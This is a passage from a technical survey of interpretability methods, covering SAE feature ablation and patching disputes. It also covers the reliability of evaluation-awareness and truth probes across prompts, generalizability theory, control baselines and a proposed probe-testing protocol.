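The distinction between value-like and pointer-like features comes from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer indicates where to find one. Value-like features are tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase.

To find value-like features, the researchers used a test that transfers information from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan but leave the city's other attributes, such as its language, unchanged. For pointer-like features, they used four tasks: copying from random word sequences, matching labels to sets of words, completing rules about made-up categories, and translation. Translation is a mixed case because it also requires vocabulary learned in training. They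 kept features that were active in at least 90 percent of a task's examples and met a similar standard within most prompt templates.

Removing nine of the pointer-like features from one SAE reduced accuracy on the label task from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6 percent on average. Targeted removal reduced accuracy more than random removal in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although the smallest drop was only 4.3 percentage points.

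But few of these features have a consistent effect. The table pools the three SAEs and leaves out value-like features with fewer than eight usable contexts. A pointer-like feature counts once for each task in which it was selected.

| Effects of removing the feature | Pointer-like (239) | Value-like (10,632) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| A few dimensions | 1.3% | 19.1% |
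| Clusters, or one line with both signs | 0% | 0.2% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.4% |
| Unclassified | 66.5% | 56.1% |

Hoang and colleagues conclude that value-like features have more structured effects, which is true of effects that span a few dimensions. But ordinary steering uses a single direction. Features with a single effect were rare in both groups and, if anything, rarer among the value-like ones. Most features remain unclassified. The value-like group may also be too broad. It includes 12,900 features from one SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary, and many of them probably have little to do with countries on their own.

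A feature with diffuse effects can still have a faithful description. Copying "apple" and copying "car" raise different logits, so even a perfectly reliable copying feature would have diffuse effects by this measure. The description "makes the copied word more likely" could be true in every context without providing a fixed vector for steering. The researchers also note that the effects may be more orderly in the layers just after the SAE than at the output.

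### Reading effects from the weights

Liu and Deng describe what a feature does without using example texts. They multiply its decoder direction by the matrix that produces the logits to score how strongly the feature directly promotes each token. One feature in Gemma-2-9B, for example, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "chilled". A similar calculation with the feature's encoder vector and the input embeddings shows which tokens tend to activate it. Two more calculations show how the feature changes which positions a given position attends to in the next attention layer, and how strongly other positions attend to it.

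One paper calls a feature semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By the decoder-based scores, an average of 24.01 percent of features met these criteria in Gemma-2-2B and 25.62 percent in Gemma-2-9B.

These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. The researchers set each one at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through the network, so half the features in that layer pass each test. There, 12.5 percent of features would pass all three tests if the tests were independent, and 50 percent if they always agreed. The pattern across layers is more informative because it changed little with other cut-offs. In Gemma, the share was high in early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from almost 0 to over 50 percent, while the encoder-based share started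 high and fell. Early features in Llama therefore seem to specialise in recognising input tokens, and late ones in predicting output tokens.

Ablation supported these predictions. Liu and Deng removed 100 semantic features per tested layer, paired each with a comparable non-semantic feature, and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. Removing the semantic feature caused the larger change in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones. Removing features with a predicted role in attention also changed attention far more than removing comparison features did. The median ratio was 43 to 2,161 for features predicted to affect what a position attends to, and 9 to 37 for those predicted to affect how much attention it receives.

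The researchers tested each feature only on the text that activated it most strongly, so these results don't show how its effect varies. The weights are the same for every input, but the calculations cover only the direct route to the output or the next attention layer. Removing a feature also changes what the layers in between do, which could produce the variation Hoang and colleagues found. Weight-based descriptions should therefore be most reliable near the end of the network, where few layers remain.

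### The dispute over patching a direction

A patch can change the output as expected even if the network doesn't normally use the patched direction. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers and then returns x:

h = (x, 0, x)  and  output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only the third hidden number carries x through the network. The first varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

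Suppose the network runs on x = 1 and researchers patch in information from x = 5. If they patch along h₃, the hidden numbers become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5. If they patch along (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, the hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1, which is also 5. This second patch takes the difference in h₁ between the two inputs and adds half of it to h₂. Makelov and colleagues call the result an illusion because it suggests that the direction carries x, when the patch changes the output through h₂, which no ordinary input does.

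The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands milk to someone, the model correctly fills in "Mary" as the recipient. Earlier work had found that one MLP layer, part of the network that processes each position separately, contributes little to this task. They trained directions to produce the largest effect when patched from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, and measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 percent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

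| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard such cases as facts about representations spread over many neurons and reject the word "illusion". Activations usually vary in some directions that later weights map to zero, so a good direction can also have a part that doesn't affect the output. They consider changing 4.2 percent of answers a failure to find relevant structure, since their own studies routinely find much higher rates. Makelov and colleagues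 had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so three with an effect of nearly 50 percent each could together change the answer.

Wu and colleagues also apply the test in the table's third row to the tiny network. They take the direction (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is good, and remove the part that can't affect the output, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20 percent of the effect remains, so the test rejects a good direction.

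This counterexample works only because the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than the length of 1 that the patching formula requires. After rescaling, the hidden numbers become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the full effect remains. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes the test after the same steps, because only one direction in this network can affect its single output. This network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from misleading ones.

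The GPT-2 results are better evidence. Replacing the whole MLP activation, which includes everything the trained direction carries, didn't weaken the model's preference for the correct name. In the residual stream, replacing either the whole activation or just the trained direction did weaken it. This supports Makelov and colleagues' doubts about the MLP direction, whatever the effect is called. It doesn't discredit patching in general, and they accept the residual-stream direction as faithful.

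### Comparison with features chosen in advance

The same three researchers later used this task to evaluate SAEs in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (ICLR 2025). They knew the relevant attributes of each sentence, including the two names and their order, so they could build a supervised dictionary with a vector for each value of each attribute. They could then edit an attribute by subtracting the vector for its current value and adding the vector for the new one. These dictionaries approximated the activations well and gave good control over the model's answers.

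The SAEs also contained interpretable features for the task, but these were less effective for controlling the model. Sometimes the features lacked a concept that mattered to the answer because a slightly stronger one overshadowed it. In other cases, a simple two-way distinction was split among many features. A poor result from ablating one SAE feature may therefore reflect a limitation of the dictionary rather than a fact about the network. The comparison requires a task whose relevant attributes researchers already know, and they rarely know these for an open-ended conversation.

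### Causal claims beyond the tested contexts

Some causal claims can be established without sampling contexts. Ablating a feature always removes its decoder direction in proportion to the feature's strength, and the weights determine which tokens that direction directly promotes, apart from normalisation. Claims about a task can also have broad support. The ablations of pointer-like features covered about a thousand prompt templates per task, so these features probably matter for new prompts of the same kind.

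Claims that a direction will make a model say something have much weaker support outside the contexts where the direction was tested. After a conversation, the direction can even have the opposite effect. Before using a direction in a new kind of context, researchers would need to test it there with several coefficients and many samples, and compare it with random directions of the same length. If the direction comes from a patching experiment, they should also check that patching the whole component has a similar effect.

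## Measuring faithfulness across contexts

Most of the experiments so far compared a few contexts at a time. To judge a summary over many contexts, researchers must combine the results into a few numbers, and some common ways of doing this hide reversals like those seen in conversation and role-play.

### What an average hides

Suppose researchers test three truth probes in the same ten contexts and get these invented results:

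| Probe | AUROC in the ten contexts | Mean | Worst | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 in all ten | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 in five, 0.79 in five | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.98 in nine, 0.08 in one | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

The spread is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Probe C is nearly perfect in nine contexts and reversed in the tenth, but it has the same mean as the other two.

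The worst score reveals the reversal if the tenth context is on the list. This score also tends to be too low, because the lowest of many noisy scores is partly due to chance. Researchers should therefore retest the worst context with new statements. The spread reflects every context, but a moderate value could come from one serious failure or several mild ones.

Some studies report |AUROC − 0.5| because the sign of their direction is arbitrary. This makes the problem worse, because probe C, which reverses, would score higher than probe A, which never does. Probe C would score 0.48 in nine contexts and 0.42 in the tenth, an average of 0.47, while probe A would score 0.39.

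### One concept and 36 pairs of prompts

That measure is standard in research on evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model represents that it is being tested. Researchers take the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use, then apply this direction to other prompts. They report the highest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer. Two earlier studies compared these scores across models and reached different conclusions about whether they rise or fall with model size.

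*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tests how much the score depends on prompt wording. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed identical task text inside each. Noël then scored every direction on the same 400 prompts in four Qwen2.5 models. The three pairs below share an evaluation framing in which human supervisors monitor the session.

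| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation with the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 pairs. A researcher could therefore have found a positive or negative trend depending on which prompt they chose.

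Four models are very few for a correlation, and the −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest one. But the differences between prompt pairs aren't just noise from the test items. When Noël calculated each pair's trend separately on two halves of the items, the two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78. The trends are therefore fairly repeatable for these four models, but they may not hold for others.

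The directions also differed between pairs of framings, with an average cosine similarity of 0.3749. Two directions from the same pair, each based on half of the items, had a similarity of 0.9995. That similarity is so high partly because the framing changes the activations in nearly the same way for every task, so a single task is enough to recover the direction almost exactly. The similarity between different pairs was still far above chance, and 27 percent of the directions' variance was common to all 36 pairs.

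Noël then divided up the variance in the scores. Only 0.8 percent of it was due to consistent differences between the models.

### Deriving the generalizability coefficient

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1970s, shows what such a division implies for future measurements. It writes the score of a model M with a prompt P on a set of items I as a sum of separate effects:

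score = average + M + P + I + MP + MI + PI + E

M is the model's general tendency to score high or low. MP is the part of the score specific to this model with this prompt, MI is the part specific to this model with this item, and E is the remainder.

Suppose researchers average each model's scores over k prompts and n sets of items. All the models receive the same prompts and items, so P, I and PI raise or lower every model equally and don't affect the comparison. The variance between the models' averages is then

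σ²(M) + σ²(MP)/k + σ²(MI)/n + σ²(E)/(kn)

If the researchers repeated the study with new prompts and items, only M would stay the same. The covariance between the two studies would therefore be σ²(M), and dividing it by the variance above gives the correlation to expect between them:

Eρ² = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MP)/k + σ²(MI)/n + σ²(E)/(kn)]

This is the generalizability coefficient. A value of 1 means new prompts and items would reproduce the differences between models exactly, and a value near 0 means they would hardly reproduce those differences.

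The example below uses invented variances of 1 for M, 40 for MP, 3 for MI and 6 for E, roughly in the proportions that Noël found.

| Prompts (k) | Sets of items (n) | Denominator | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 40 + 3 + 6 = 50 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 + 40 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 41.09 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 + 0.4 + 3 + 0.06 = 4.46 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.03 + 0.0006 = 1.43 | 0.70 |

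With a single prompt, the 40 makes up nearly the whole denominator, and it can be reduced by adding prompts but not by adding items. Once there are many prompts, items become the main source of error, so it is worth adding more items too.

Noël's figures follow this pattern. The coefficient was 0.018 for one prompt pair and one sample of items. It would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited items, but to 0.541 with unlimited prompts and the study's number of items.

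A researcher who retested the models with new items but the same prompt would miss the problem, because the 40 would count as a real difference between models. The coefficient in the first row would then be 41/50, or 0.82. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes the same inflation in essay scoring, where agreement between raters looks high mainly because the essay question is fixed.

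### How many prompts are enough

With the variances Noël measured, adding prompts alone cannot raise the coefficient to the usual target of 0.80; the number of items must also grow. Noël's recommendation of about nine prompts therefore assumes that models really differ as much as published scores suggest. Those scores span 0.102 across the four models, while the averages over all 36 pairs span only 0.023. The variances measured in another family, OLMo-2, gave a similar number, ten. Nine may still be too few, because an analysis that treats the evaluation and deployment framings separately requires 56 evaluation framings.

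The exact values are uncertain. By one consistent calculation, the coefficient was 0.012 for Qwen2.5, 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.263 for OLMo-2, and the models' share of the variance ranged from 0.8 to 13.1 percent. Noël gives no confidence intervals for the variances, and each family had only four to six models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to five models' safety scores and found a coefficient of 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

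A low coefficient can also mean that the models are alike. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), the raters agreed well, but one trait had a coefficient of only 0.60 because nearly every model scored close to the maximum. If four sizes of Qwen2.5 are about equally aware of tests, even a good probe would give a low coefficient. Noël accepts that the study doesn't show whether models represent being evaluated. The study also doesn't overturn every earlier result. The largest published trend, across 15 models, fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 after the one correction that Noël could apply.

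Like the prompts, how the procedure is implemented is a hidden choice. Noël ran 12 versions that were all consistent with the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include. These differences accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance, more than any other source.

The same formula can be used to compare several probes for one network, with M standing for the probe and P for the context. A large MP then means that different probes work best in different contexts. For a claim about a probe's absolute accuracy, the variances of P, I and PI also count as error, because an unusually easy context would raise every probe's score.

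### Random labels and content-free directions

A high score can also come from something other than the concept. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how accurate a probe can be by memorising. They assigned each word a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence, so "ferry" might always count as an adverb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

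For ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted real parts of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy and randomly assigned ones with 71.2 percent. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have done nearly as well by memorising.

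*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task as unlike natural language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control. Another criticism comes from *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which found that accuracy on the control fell substantially when the network had random weights, so this accuracy depends on the network's representations as well as on the probe.

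This control gives each word the same label in every sentence, so it can't detect a probe that responds to the context instead of the concept, but shuffling labels within each context can. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict success from activations at different positions, shuffling the labels among activations at the same position so that each position's success rate stayed the same. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so they had learned more than the position. The same check would also suit the conversations in which a turn's position alone predicted whether a question was answerable.

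For difference-of-means directions, Noël kept the whole procedure and randomised only the labels. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two activations in pair i, the control direction is

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where each sᵢ is 1 or −1 at random. Such a direction should contain almost nothing about evaluation. Its score is still well above 0, because the method takes the highest value over all layers and ignores the sign. Noël applied the control to one of the earlier studies, using both prompt formats found in its code. The control reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores. In one format, a single model clearly beat it. In the other, two different models did.

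This control works only if aᵢ − bᵢ varies across pairs. If it were the same vector for every pair, d would be a multiple of it and get the same score as the real direction. This was not a serious problem in the earlier study's data, where the difference for a single pair had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction. For pairs with identical task text, random directions are a safer control.

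### Surface-form baselines

Another check is whether a classifier that has no access to the network can also tell the two classes of prompts apart. Noël trained one on word counts from the 400 test prompts, and it separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.993. The "testing" prompts were multiple-choice questions, with words such as "choices", while the "deployment" prompts were real requests from users. A high score on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that the probes detect anything other than format, though this doesn't prove that they rely on format.

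*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the format of prompts from their purpose. Its probes for Llama-3.1-8B labelled each prompt as evaluation or deployment. The usual training data contain only the first and last rows of this table.

| Prompts | Called "evaluation" after usual training | After training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
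| Casual text from an evaluation dataset | 0.0% | 100% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual probe clearly followed the format, but it is less clear that the second probe detects evaluation. The casual text consists of opening lines from an existing dialogue dataset, and these lines contain no sign of a test. A probe that recognises all of them may have learned what that dataset looks like, since its training data came from the same four sources.

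A control can also remove too much. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that distinguished three types of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance after they removed everything in the activations that the source dataset and two other format features could predict. But each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so this control would remove the differences between the types even if the network represented the type of reasoning itself. To separate the type of reasoning from its source, researchers would need a dataset that contains more than one type.

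### Deleting and inserting concepts

Deletion tests check whether a network's output depends on the concepts in an explanation. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses them for image classifiers. Its method approximates the activations for one class of images as sums of 25 concept directions with non-negative weights. Earlier methods, such as ICE and CRAFT, choose the directions by reconstruction error alone. FACE also penalises directions if the classifier's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

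The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the r concepts by their estimated importance.
2. Set the strength of the most important concept to 0, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the classifier.
3. Record the accuracy A₁, then repeat with the top two concepts, the top three and so on.
4. Add up the losses and divide: deletion score = Σ (A₀ − Aₖ) / (r + 1), where A₀ is the accuracy before any deletion.

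If there are four concepts and accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the score is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 1) / 5 = 0.64. A higher score means the top-ranked concepts mattered more. The insertion test starts with every strength at 0, restores the concepts in order of importance and measures the area under the accuracy curve.

| Method (ResNet-34 classifier, ImageNet photographs) | Insertion | Deletion |
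|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 |

Part of FACE's lead in deletion may come from a higher starting point. For pictures of trains in another dataset, CRAFT's reconstruction preserved only 40 percent of the correct predictions. CRAFT's deletion score for that class could therefore be at most about 0.38, even with a perfect ranking.

Deletion also creates unnatural inputs. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied similar tests that replace pixels instead of concepts. The ranking of more than 15 explanation methods changed depending on what replaced the pixels, such as grey or random noise. Insertion gave a more stable ranking, but 80 percent of its score came from images unlike anything the network normally sees. Setting most of an activation's concepts to 0 could cause the same problem, since accuracy may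 drop because the activation is unusual rather than because the concept is important.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier in which the contributions of all concepts add up exactly to the output score, so their importance doesn't have to be estimated. However, the weights behind these contributions change with the image, so a concept's exact contribution in one image doesn't predict its contribution in another.

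FACE scores are averages over correctly classified images of each class. A classifier might recognise horses in fields by the grass and horses in stables by their shape, and an average would mix the two. Running the test separately on images of fields and stables would show the difference.

### The token at which researchers measure an effect

Ablation tests on language models involve a similar choice, because an SAE feature is active on many tokens. Researchers usually remove the feature at the token where it is strongest, but Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this token depends on the SAE. A feature's effect may therefore appear to differ between two SAEs only because researchers measured it at different tokens.

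To test this, Noël trained six SAEs for each of two Gemma models. All six started from the same weights and differed in one training choice, so a given feature should mean much the same in each. The token selected for a feature matched between two SAEs for only 13.9 percent of features in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3 percent in Gemma-3-1B. Picking at random from the tokens where a feature was active would have produced a match 3.5 percent of the time in Gemma-2-2B. Matches became rarer with more text because there were more tokens to choose from.

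Noël then removed each feature and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The table shows the share of variance that looked like disagreement between SAEs about particular features.

| Tokens used | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Each SAE's own strongest tokens | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| The same tokens for all six SAEs | 0.0% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement came from the choice of tokens. With another rule for choosing the common tokens, the figure for the smaller model was 6.3 percent, so the size of the improvement in that model is uncertain. The comparison also covers only features active at common tokens in all six SAEs, which were about half of those tested in the larger model and a third in the smaller one.

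The problem also affects SAEs that Google trained on far more data. Across 15 pairs of these SAEs, matched features had the same strongest token 30 to 48 percent of the time.

In an earlier analysis of Gemma-2-2B, differences between tokens accounted for 67.4 percent of the variance in a feature's effect, more than differences between features and differences between SAEs combined. A single ablation score therefore depends on the chosen token at least as much as on the feature. It also depends on the size of the intervention. In one comparison, rare features seemed to have weaker effects than features from a random dictionary, but stronger ones after Noël divided each effect by the size of the change to the activation.

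### A test protocol

The following protocol combines these methods for a truth probe. It places the same 200 statements in six kinds of context, such as plain text, role-play and long conversations, with ten wordings of each kind.

1. **Fix the claim.** Write down the layer, the token position, what "true" means in each context and the lowest acceptable AUROC, then freeze the probe. A good result then can't come from choices made after seeing the scores.
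2. **Separate truth from its closest alternatives.** Include true statements that the role forbids and false ones that it requires, and use every format for both. A probe for the prescribed answer or the format will fail here.
3. **Combine every wording with every statement.** If scores vary as much between wordings as between kinds of context, an apparent effect of context may belong to a single prompt.
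4. **Report each context separately.** Give the AUROC with its sign, the error rate at one fixed cut-off, and the mean, worst score and spread. This exposes reversals and uniform shifts that an average hides. Retesting the worst context with new statements rules out bad luck.
5. **Run the controls.** Train one probe on labels shuffled within each context and a classifier on word counts. If the real probe clearly beats both on the same test data, then position, layer selection and vocabulary can't fully explain its score.
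6. **Examine the failures.** Where the frozen probe fails, train a new one on that context and another on all contexts together. If both succeed, the failure doesn't show that the network's code has changed.
7. **Test what the direction causes.** Change the activations along it in each context, at tokens chosen in advance, and divide the effect by the size of the change. Compare it with at least 20 random directions of the same length. This excludes effects that any disturbance of that size would produce.
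8. **Open a reserved context.** Keep a seventh kind, such as characters who are sincerely mistaken, out of every earlier step. Success there can't come from tuning the probe to the other six.

For a described SAE feature, researchers replace AUROC in step 4 with precision and sensitivity in each context. In step 7, they should ablate the feature at several tokens and report the range of effects.
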